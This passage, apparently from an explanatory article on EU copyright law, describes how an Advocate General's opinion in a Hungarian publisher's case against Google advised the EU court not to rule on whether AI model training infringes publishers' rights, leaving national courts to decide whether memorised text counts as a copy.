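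The EU's highest court may not resolve the disagreement soon. In the OpenAI case, the Munich court mentioned a pending Hungarian case against Google, in which the European Audiovisual Observatory expected the EU court to clarify the relevant law. But *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) advised the judges in November not to answer the questions about training. According to the opinion, nothing indicated that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles, and training was not an "online use" of them, which is what the publisher's right covers. If the judges follow this advice, national courts will have to keep deciding whether a memorised text is a copy.
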